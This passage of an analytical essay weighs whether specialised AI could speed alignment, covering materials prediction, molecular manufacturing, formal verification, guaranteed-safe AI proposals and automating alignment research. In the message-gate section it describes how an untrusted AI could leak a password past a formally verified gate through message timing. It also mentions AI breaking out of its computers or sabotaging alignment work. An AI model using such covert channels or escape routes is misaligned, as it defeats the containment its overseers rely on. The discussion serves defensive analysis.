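Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, suspected that very many were. They examined 250 entries from one part of the database and ten chosen at random from the whole. Each of the ten was closely related to a known structure. They also counted almost 42,000 compounds, about 11% of the total, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium and technetium. These compounds are unlikely to have practical uses. A tonne of uranium ore, for example, yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium.

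Their most important criticism concerns order. Many of the predicted crystals place very similar elements, such as terbium and samarium, in separate positions, although in a real crystal the two would almost certainly mix at random. The standard calculations describe matter at absolute zero, where entropy does not count. At the temperatures at which chemists make crystals, entropy favours disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by

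$$k T \ln 2$$

per shared position, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. Unless the orderly arrangement saves more energy than that, the atoms will tend to mix, and the result is often a compound that chemists already know.

### The A-Lab and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023), published in the same issue of *Nature*, describes a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that tries to make predicted compounds. For each target, a model trained on published experiments proposes up to five recipes, and another chooses the temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and put the product in an X-ray machine. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. If less than half of the product is the target, a learning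 algorithm works out which intermediate reactions wasted the ingredients and suggests a different recipe.

The A-Lab ran for 17 days and carried out 353 experiments. According to the corrected paper, it made 36 of its 57 targets, or 63%, although only 30% of the recipes worked. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36. Most of the failures involved reactions that were too slow. In two of these cases, people obtained the target by grinding the products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

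The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Ordered and disordered crystals can produce nearly identical X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software did not reliably distinguish them.

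Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of this in *Author Correction* (January 2026). After checking the patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of the successes and called four others inconclusive. They also said that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which Leeman and colleagues would not. So the A-Lab showed that robots can work out how to make unfamiliar compounds, but it is poor evidence that AI can discover new ones. The 2026 review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

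### Newer tests of predicted compounds

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays.

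Three of the 34 passed, and all three contain platinum. A fourth formed an ordered structure that was also new, but not the predicted one. Ten targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and eleven separated into several substances. Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked at a model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave the three successful compounds a chance of 20% or less, and no target with an estimate above 50% succeeded. Such a simple filter could save laboratories many failed attempts, although several targets with low estimates failed too.

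Di Gianluca and colleagues also collected earlier tests. Gautier's group predicted compounds within one well-understood family, while Narayan's group tried sulfides and selenides in combinations with no known compound. Prein's group took its targets from a database.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Predicted compound formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | 0 |
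| Szymanski and colleagues (A-Lab) | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |

Success rates for predicted materials range from 0 to 94%, so no single rate applies in general. Gautier's group did best by relying on what chemists already knew about one family of materials, an advantage that an AI loses when it searches the whole periodic table.

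Generative models propose structures directly, often to match a requested property, instead of altering known crystals and filtering the results. These models have run into the same difficulty. MatterGen, a Microsoft model, proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and a laboratory made a disordered form of it. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made that form in 1971.

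Automation has not closed the gap between prediction and synthesis. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that predictions outnumber new syntheses by orders of magnitude, and that automated laboratories have not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Papers often leave out details that determine whether a recipe works, which limits what an AI can learn from them. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a survey in which laboratories had made only 2% of more than 50,000 predicted compounds. That figure understates the quality of the predictions if nobody has tried to make most of the compounds, but it does show how many remain to be made.

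### From a compound to a useful material

Cheetham and Seshadri point out that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a material that has been made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. By that standard, the 528 promising lithium conductors on GNoME's list are designs. They might one day be useful in batteries, but first someone has to make them, measure their properties and test whether they survive repeated charging.

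Automated laboratories have done well at improving materials already known to be useful. One system in the 2026 review of self-driving laboratories adjusted ten settings for making perovskite solar cells, a cheap alternative to silicon ones, and reached efficiencies above 23%. Another can make and test about 216 thin-film devices in a working day. Each test gives a clear score within hours, so the system has plenty of data to learn from.

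If one prediction in ten yields a new compound, and one new compound in a hundred beats the existing material for some purpose, a project would need roughly 1,000 attempts for each improvement. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, that would take about 300 days, which is practical. Turning the improved compound into a reliable detector or chip would probably take much longer, and AI would speed up only some of that work.

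A specialised materials AI could plausibly make modest improvements to microscopes and computers within a few years. A pivotal act, as Yudkowsky defines it, requires something much more powerful, and molecular manufacturing is the materials technology that people most often suggest for it.

### What molecular manufacturing would be

In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler argued that machines could instead hold reactive molecules in chosen positions, so that bonds form only where a program specifies. He designed molecular gears, bearings and arms, and proposed factories that would use them to build large objects from the bottom up. He argued that such machines were possible under the laws of physics, although nobody yet had the tools to build them.

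The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to put these ideas into practice, imagined a desktop machine that would take in electricity and simple molecules such as propane and produce a wide range of diamond-like products, with every atom in its planned place. Such a factory could also build another factory. If each one copied itself in a day, one factory would become about a billion in a month. Supporters therefore think the technology could rapidly supply brain probes, computers or Drexler's defences, and people fear it for the same reason.

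Yudkowsky thinks biology shows that programmable molecular factories are physically feasible, since a living cell already reads instructions from its genes, assembles complicated machines molecule by molecule, and copies itself. He also thinks engineers could improve on cells. Evolution has to work through small changes to proteins, which hold their folded shapes largely through weak forces, while an engineer could choose stiff, strongly bonded structures like diamond. He compares this to the difference between birds and aeroplanes.

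Cells show that some molecular factories are possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a diamond factory is possible, or that there is a practical way to build the first one. They work in water, with flexible parts and random collisions, and the flexibility is part of how enzymes function. Other critics doubt that tiny machines could replicate in the wild. *grey goo is unlikely*, for example, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae, and that machines made of something rare would have the same problem. This is a weak objection to a factory on a desk, because its owners can supply whatever it needs.

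### The attempt to build with diamond

The essay *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, describes how far the Nanofactory Collaboration got. The group planned to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a sharp tool, press them onto a diamond surface and pull the tool away. Machines would then repeat this many times in parallel. The group hoped to have the basic methods by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

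One of its studies used DFT to calculate the energy changes in these steps. When the tool touches the surface, the carbon pair bonds to it and releases about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force. But tearing the pair off the surface takes less energy than leaving it there. In a simulation, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five attempts, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a more detailed simulation from a later paper by the group, the germanium tool always succeeded. The essay's author found this surprising.

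Experiments could have settled which simulation was right, but the project had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic of Drexler's ideas. His team gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is extremely hard to image, and without an image nobody can tell whether the atoms are in the right place. The team switched to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch with a microscope tip. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond, though at least two private companies are now working on similar ideas.

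The author, who admits to not being an expert on the topic, guesses that molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. This guess assumes a field with very little money, and a well-funded programme could be much faster. But the story shows that an obstacle no design study had considered, in this case the difficulty of seeing the surface, can stop a project.

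### The cost of accurate calculation

AI could help most if it could find the right tools and reactions by calculation. The laws that govern electrons are known, so in principle a computer could predict every step. In practice the cost rises very steeply with the number of atoms. For DFT, the time $t$ needed for $N$ atoms of the same material grows roughly as

$$t(N) = t_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^3,$$

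where $t_0$ is the time for $N_0$ atoms. Ten times as many atoms therefore take about a thousand times as much computation. If 100 atoms take an hour, 1,000 atoms take about six weeks and 10,000 atoms take 114 years.

With more accurate methods, computing time grows even faster. For one widely trusted method, it grows with the seventh power of $N$, so ten times as many atoms take ten million times as long. Even if this method also needed only an hour for 100 atoms, it would need more than a thousand years for 1,000. To simulate movement, a computer must also repeat the calculation for every femtosecond or so (a millionth of a billionth of a second). A gear that takes a microsecond to turn would need about a billion repetitions. Merchant and colleagues say that routine simulations with DFT cover only hundreds of atoms for hundreds of picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds).

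Machine learning can get around some of this, because a neural network can learn from many DFT calculations and then estimate the forces between atoms with far less computation. Merchant and colleagues trained one on GNoME's data and found that it worked well on melted crystals and on crystals with missing atoms, although its training data included neither. When they tested it on identifying good conductors among 623 compositions not used in training, its errors fell steadily as the training data increased.

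Critics reply that this comparison was also with DFT. A network trained on DFT reproduces its errors, and common versions of DFT model the weak attractions between molecules poorly. Designs for molecular machines depend on those attractions and on reactions at unusual surfaces, where few experiments exist to reveal an error. Nobody has an archive of measured molecular machine parts comparable to the Protein Data Bank. Two approximations might therefore give different answers about whether a tool will release its carbon atoms, as they did for the germanium tip, and further thought alone would not show which was right.

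### Whether a cleverer designer could skip the laboratory

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that even a superintelligence would need extensive experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because others have already studied every component. Nanomachines don't have such well-studied components yet. Their designer would need first-rate laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how each one failed, which would probably take years, according to the essay.

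Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, as people did tell him. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of specially chosen proteins with simple folding paths, and AlphaFold later went well beyond that by predicting the folding of natural ones. A designer of nanomachines could likewise choose the parts whose behaviour is easiest to predict.

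This reply is a good warning against confident claims of impossibility, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can skip the experiments, because AlphaFold depended on five decades of laboratory work. A better argument is that designers are free to choose predictable parts. Another commenter quoted Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which points out that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Even now, engineers find the strength of a particular steel by pulling on a sample until it breaks, not by calculation, and then design around the result with a margin for error.

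Drexler's point suggests that if experimenters found a few reliable reactions and measured the properties of some stiff parts, engineers could combine those parts without modelling every electron, just as they design circuits without simulating the physics of each transistor. A specialised AI would be least useful at the start, when researchers need to find the first reliable reactions, and very useful once engineers are combining parts, because large, slow, rigid parts obey much simpler equations.

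If the critics are right, molecular manufacturing is a poor way to rescue alignment quickly, even with Yudkowsky's AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology. But a hostile AI would face the same delay. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* draws the hopeful conclusion that people could study and correct very capable AI systems for years before one could replace the human workers it depends on. The essay also warns that a project in a hurry to build nanomachines might give its AI whatever physical means it asked for, which would make this a dangerous first task for an AI that was not fully aligned.

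### What evidence would settle the dispute

A blind contest like the one for protein structure would test the claim that calculation can replace experiments. Organisers would choose reactions that nobody had tried, such as moving a particular group of atoms from a tool to a surface, and entrants would predict the outcomes before laboratories ran them. If the best models were usually right about surfaces and tools unlike those in their training data, the critics' main argument would be much weaker. Laboratory work would still limit progress if the models did well only on familiar cases.

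Experimenters would also have to show that they can place atoms reliably, because errors accumulate. Suppose a small part needs 1,000 placements and the machine cannot correct mistakes. If each placement is 99% reliable, only about one part in 23,000 comes out perfect, since $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. At 99.99%, about nine in ten do. A single successful placement on diamond would be a milestone, but it would provide little evidence that factories could work. A small three-dimensional structure that several laboratories could build repeatedly would be much stronger evidence.

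Recording how many experiments each new reaction takes would also help. If the first takes a thousand and the twentieth takes ten, researchers are learning rules that carry over to new reactions, and an AI could use them to plan much of the remaining work. If the twentieth still takes a thousand, a complete factory would take decades even with an excellent designer.

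## Mathematical proof and verified software and hardware

Mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, while molecular manufacturing may require years of them. A computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, so an AI that finds proofs has better ground truth than one that designs proteins or crystals. However, developers lack a theorem whose proof would make AI safer.

### How a proof checker works

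Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A proof checker can be very simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one for the language Metamath that is 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a prover has two options at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ candidate proofs, or about $10^{30}$. If it can guess a halfway result and prove each half separately, the number falls to $2 \times 2^{50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Much of the skill in proving theorems is therefore finding good halfway results.

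Proof checkers are also useful for training, because they can score millions of attempts with little computation. David Dalrymple, a researcher at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, writes in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than an ordinary software test. A program can pass a test by handling only the cases it covers, while a proof has to cover every case.

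### An example: a gate for messages

Formal verification applies the same method to programs. Suppose an untrusted AI runs on an isolated computer, and a small program called the gate decides which of its messages may leave. The engineers want messages to reach only approved addresses. Let $L$ be the list of messages the AI tries to send, $G(L)$ the messages the gate lets through, $a(m)$ the address on message $m$, and $A$ the set of approved addresses. The specification is

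$$\text{for every list } L \text{ and every message } m \text{ in } G(L), \quad a(m) \in A.$$

The program reads the messages one at a time, passes a message on if its address is in $A$, and otherwise deletes it.

The proof works by induction on the length of the list. If the list is empty, nothing leaves, so the specification holds. If it holds for every list of $n$ messages, it also holds for $n+1$, because the gate either deletes the additional message, which changes nothing, or passes it on, which it does only if the address is approved. The specification therefore holds for lists of any length. An engineer can write this proof in Lean in a few lines, and it covers every possible list, which no amount of testing could do.

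A gate that deletes everything would also meet this specification. The engineers can rule that out by also requiring the gate to let through every message to an approved address. A more serious problem is that the specification ignores timing. The AI could wait one second between messages to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. Anyone watching the traffic could then read a twelve-character password from 96 gaps. The proof would still be correct, but engineers who relied on the words "formally verified" would wrongly believe the gate was secure.

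### From AlphaProof to general models

AlphaProof, the first AI to do well at a major mathematics competition by writing formal proofs, was fairly specialised. Google DeepMind built it on the same approach as AlphaZero, its game-playing system. AlphaProof trained on a huge collection of problems translated into Lean, learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system attempted the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

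In July 2025 a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) noted that research groups had moved from generating large amounts of Lean data and training on it, much as AlphaZero trained on Go, to teaching general language models to write Lean. That month, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language.

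General models then began producing research results. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an early version of its next major model, Astra. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

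### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says it expanded such tests after scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks were close to their maximum. The claims listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, and of a weak version of the Riemann Hypothesis.

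Nobody has yet independently checked most of these results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People must check the others, which takes months or years for a major result. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An advisory panel of mathematicians helped plan the release but has not endorsed the results. The panel recommends that companies publish their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI reportedly did not. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much guidance the model received.

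A human still needs to read a result that Lean accepts, because the formal statement may differ from the theorem the manuscript claims. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, since there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can validly prove a statement they didn't intend. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

If each family in the release answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for fewer than one problem in ten. A checker is valuable at that success rate because failed attempts then waste only computing time, not the weeks a specialist may need to refute each plausible but wrong proof.

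### Whether a prover can stay narrow

General models now lead in mathematics, even though AI for this field should be easy to keep narrow, since a prover needs no information about people. ARIA had set aside £18 million for specialised AI that would use its verification tools, but cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that general models would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

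A proof from a general model is as trustworthy as one from a specialist, because the same checker verifies both. But the checker examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't prevent a capable general model from attacking the computer it runs on while it is supposed to be searching for a proof, or from helping its developers with more dangerous work. A developer worried about these risks still has a reason to use a specialist.

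A specialist might also be good enough, because verifying ordinary software involves many long proofs but usually few deep ideas. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that good programmers split a large program into parts and already have an informal argument for why each part works. A prover trained only on code and formal mathematics could fill in the details. Writing the specification takes much broader knowledge, as the timing problem shows, and a cautious project would leave this task to people.

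### Plans to prove that an AI is safe

Dalrymple has suggested a kind of theorem that might answer Yudkowsky's doubt that proofs alone could save the world. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written in 2022 under the name davidad, he proposed that people and AI systems build a formal model, understandable to human experts, of the relevant parts of the world. People would also state formally which outcomes to avoid. An AI would then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), but could act on it only after a checker had verified a proof that the policy stayed within these limits.

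A commenter illustrated the plan with the standard alignment puzzle of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. The theorem would state that a given policy very probably does this under every model in a large set. If one of those models is close enough to reality to expose any harmful side effect, a harmful policy cannot satisfy the theorem. The commenter also warned that finding such a policy may amount to building an aligned AGI, and that any system clever enough to find it would exploit whatever was overlooked in formulating the theorem.

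The plan takes its name from Drexler's open agency model, in which separate systems propose, judge and carry out plans. Drexler stresses that systems with separate tasks need not have narrow abilities, so general models could fill these roles too.

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and others generalised the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An AI system would come with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had better theory.

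ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to put this into practice. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. Its original aim was to demonstrate "gatekeepers", which would let powerful AI act only after a check of this kind, and to win international support for requiring them. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has turned to tools that help large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and to applications in cybersecurity. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still invited applications from teams that want to verify security components.

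Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and build the requirement into hardware. Powerful chips would run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the code and proofs. DNA synthesisers and drones would likewise carry out only jobs that came with a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the approved programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Developers would train a network, work out what it had learned, and rewrite that as code. They concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to explain its own knowledge, so they hope a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first one's internals. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model, which makes it the most doubtful step in their plan.

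### The specification problem

Critics object that nobody can write the specification or the world model for most of the harms that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what happens next, so a proof of safety would need a very detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

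*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe AI, nobody could prove that it was safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove this about a real AGI, rather than an imaginary one with unlimited computing power. It also quotes the intuition that proving anything interesting about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. This intuition is too pessimistic about software that engineers design to be provable. They have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, although it took enormous effort. A neural network with billions of parameters would be much harder to verify.

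Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The guaranteed probability of staying safe for a thousand steps is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but the engineers can't get $\varepsilon$ from the proof. They would have to estimate it from evidence and judgement, which the guarantee was supposed to improve on.

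The same paper argues that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need one. But people may be unable to interpret the AI's model. The defenders' model also has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker needs only one that does. A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

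Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier could require safety for every behaviour in a wide range, without predicting which one will occur. This works well for the gate, which blocks unapproved addresses whatever its operators do, but badly for a chatbot, because if users might do anything, some could use almost any useful answer to do harm.

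Davidad therefore wants to specify much less than everything people value. The specification would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic standard of living, much as laws clearly define particular crimes. That is far more realistic than defining harm in general. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents could also learn models that a verifier can analyse, and measure how far these simplified models depart from what the agents observe. For now, engineers can write adequate models mostly of things they built themselves, such as aircraft controls and computer programs.

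### Verified software against intruders

Software is therefore the most promising place to start. Verified software could make it harder for thieves to copy a powerful model, or for the model to break out of the computers it runs on. These protections would give researchers more time to align the model, though they would not align it themselves.

The American defence agency DARPA tested the approach about a decade ago in a programme called HACMS. Its engineers put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. Professional attackers spent a long time trying to break in, and Ammann reports that the components held up. The work needed for a proof has usually grown very quickly with the size of the program, which is why most software still has no proof, but AI could change that. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified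 firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they used to send over private wires. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London startup raised $2.2 million from investors for an AI tool that looks for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But a system that meets this specification would still admit someone who tricked an employee into revealing a password. A proof about software also covers only what its model of the hardware includes. In 2018 researchers described Spectre, a family of attacks that could extract secrets even from a program free of ordinary bugs, by measuring how long a processor takes to do certain things.

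An AI that reasons well about code is useful to attackers too. Anthropic has spent about $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography, according to Willison. Defenders gain more in the long run, because a proof rules out a whole class of attacks on a program. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it only until someone fixes it. In the short run attackers may gain more, since old unverified software will remain in use for years.

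### Chips that check limits on training

Verified hardware could buy time by letting governments check whether developers are obeying a limit on AI training, if governments ever agreed on one. Suppose they capped each training run at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and a typical AI chip did $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

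or the work of nearly 8,000 chips for a year. Enforcement could then work as follows:

1. Each chip counts its operations and records which other chips it exchanges data with.
2. It signs these records with a secret key, so that nobody can forge them.
3. Inspectors add up the records of chips that worked together.
4. A chip stops after a fixed number of operations unless it receives a new licence with the inspectors' signature.

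A theorem-proving AI could help verify the circuits that do the counting and signing. Chip makers have routinely used automated provers to check designs since about 2000, so this would be a modest extension of existing practice.

The casing is harder, because the owner of a chip can open it, heat it or change its voltage. Tegmark and Omohundro describe sensors that detect such attacks and erase the chip's secret key. Without its key, the chip could no longer sign records, so inspectors would know that someone had interfered with it. Apple and Intel already build protected areas for keys into some of their processors. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Such a proof would need an accurate model of the chip's physics. They also warn that saboteurs could easily disable other people's machines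 by triggering this self-destruction.

Even with a perfect chip, someone would still have to specify the limit. A developer could split one large run into several that appear separate, or train a model to just below the limit and continue under another name. Chips made before the rule would have no counters. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down everyone else's computers. As a partial answer, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that secure hardware enforce the voting rules for changing the system. That would make it harder for one government to seize control in secret, but it would not help if the governments that wrote the voting rules agreed to misuse them.

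## Having AI do alignment research directly

Emulated or enhanced researchers, better materials and verified software would all help alignment from outside the field. The main alternative is to have AI do alignment research directly, which wouldn't require scanning a brain or waiting for enhanced researchers to grow up.

### Carlsmith's case for AI labour

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, favours the direct plan mainly because he fears that time will be short. As AI takes over building better AI, its capabilities may improve very quickly. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, and could not keep up unless AI also did much of their work.

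In the previous essay in the series, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already control to improve their safeguards, which let them use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop, or help people slow it down.

He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If governments and companies can manage only one pause in AI development, he thinks there is a case for saving it for this period, because AI could then work on alignment during the pause. But he cautions that the sweet spot may not exist or may be short, and he admits that a promise to pause at the last moment invites scepticism.

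His main milestone is an "alignment MVP", a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. In business, an MVP (minimum viable product) is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An AI that could do the work but sabotaged it would not count. People might still supervise an alignment MVP and check its results.

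Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be one. So if people could solve the whole problem unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP first, and would probably finish sooner. The MVP might also help them find a solution they couldn't have found alone. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that building the MVP is much easier than solving the whole problem. If most of the difficulty lies in making any expert-level AI researcher trustworthy, the plan postpones little of it. Carlsmith doubts that most of it lies there, because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own.

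### When enhanced people would do better

Even with plenty of time, people might be unable to build an alignment MVP, or they might build one and find that it can't solve the rest of the problem. They could then give up on superintelligence, or take what Carlsmith calls the "enhanced human labor" path and use emulation or biological enhancement, perhaps developed with AI's help, to produce better human researchers.

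Carlsmith considers this path because an alignment MVP probably requires some success in giving AI human-like values, whereas enhanced people might have such values by default. That is a good reason if people can't build a trustworthy AI researcher, but not if they build one and it fails, since values were not the problem. In a footnote, he adds that anyone who expects even an alignment MVP to fail needs "some story" about why enhanced people would succeed.

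Being able to emulate today's best researchers would not be a reason to prefer people to AI, since an alignment MVP would already match those researchers and could probably run fast and in many copies too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reason, since they want people who surpass Einstein at noticing their own errors. But a trustworthy AI researcher might also help build a more capable successor. Preferring enhanced people therefore requires believing that improving a human brain a little is less likely to corrupt its values than improving an AI is. That seems plausible for small improvements, since the enhanced brain would still work in largely the same way.

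Carlsmith disagrees with MIRI's leaders, who want enhancement to come first. He thinks it would be foolish to give up now on what may be the most powerful tool available, especially before anyone has tried very seriously to use it. He also worries that the long pause they call for may be hard to achieve.

### Whether alignment could be the single domain

A single-domain system for alignment would combine the two plans, but it would face the lack of ground truth that If Anyone Builds It describes. A protein model can make thousands of wrong predictions in training without hurting anyone. The decisive test of a plan for aligning superintelligence is to build the superintelligence and see what it does, and people might not survive a failure.

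Alignment also draws on many other fields. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's list of what an AI would have to understand to work on it, which includes AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security. A developer who wanted to keep a scientific system ignorant of people and of AI would withhold nearly everything on this list. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reason to use AI in narrower sciences, but he still thinks the additional risk of having AI do alignment research is worth taking, because today's leading models have already learned about all these subjects from the internet.

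That answers the objection for general models that already exist, but it doesn't justify teaching the same subjects to a new specialised one. Yudkowsky considered the narrower option dangerous too. In the same passage, he imagines an AI that understands biology well enough to find a treatment that makes adults smarter, and says building it would probably get people killed.

Whether alignment research lacks ground truth depends on the kind of research. Some projects only have to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks. Others resemble physics or biology. One group trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also began to misbehave in other ways. Researchers can repeat such an experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds of research, because people have a good record of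 judging such work. Experiments on AI are also much faster than experiments on brains, and researchers can read and change any part of a model.

He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people have to judge before they can test it or prove it correct. Examples include deciding which dangers are realistic, and whether a mass of evidence shows that a model is safe to release. This work is similar to philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements last a long time. Einstein's theory of relativity does not count as conceptual, because physicists could test its predictions. Yudkowsky's example is that people worried about AI have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, although both men are honest. Such people would have even more trouble with an AI that might be lying.

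Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. If one way of questioning the model, such as having two copies debate, reliably led the physicists to the right answer, people might use it to judge alignment arguments too. The experiment is practical, but it relies on string theorists to check the answers. Nobody can yet check answers about superintelligence this way, so deciding whether the method still works for them would itself be a conceptual judgement.

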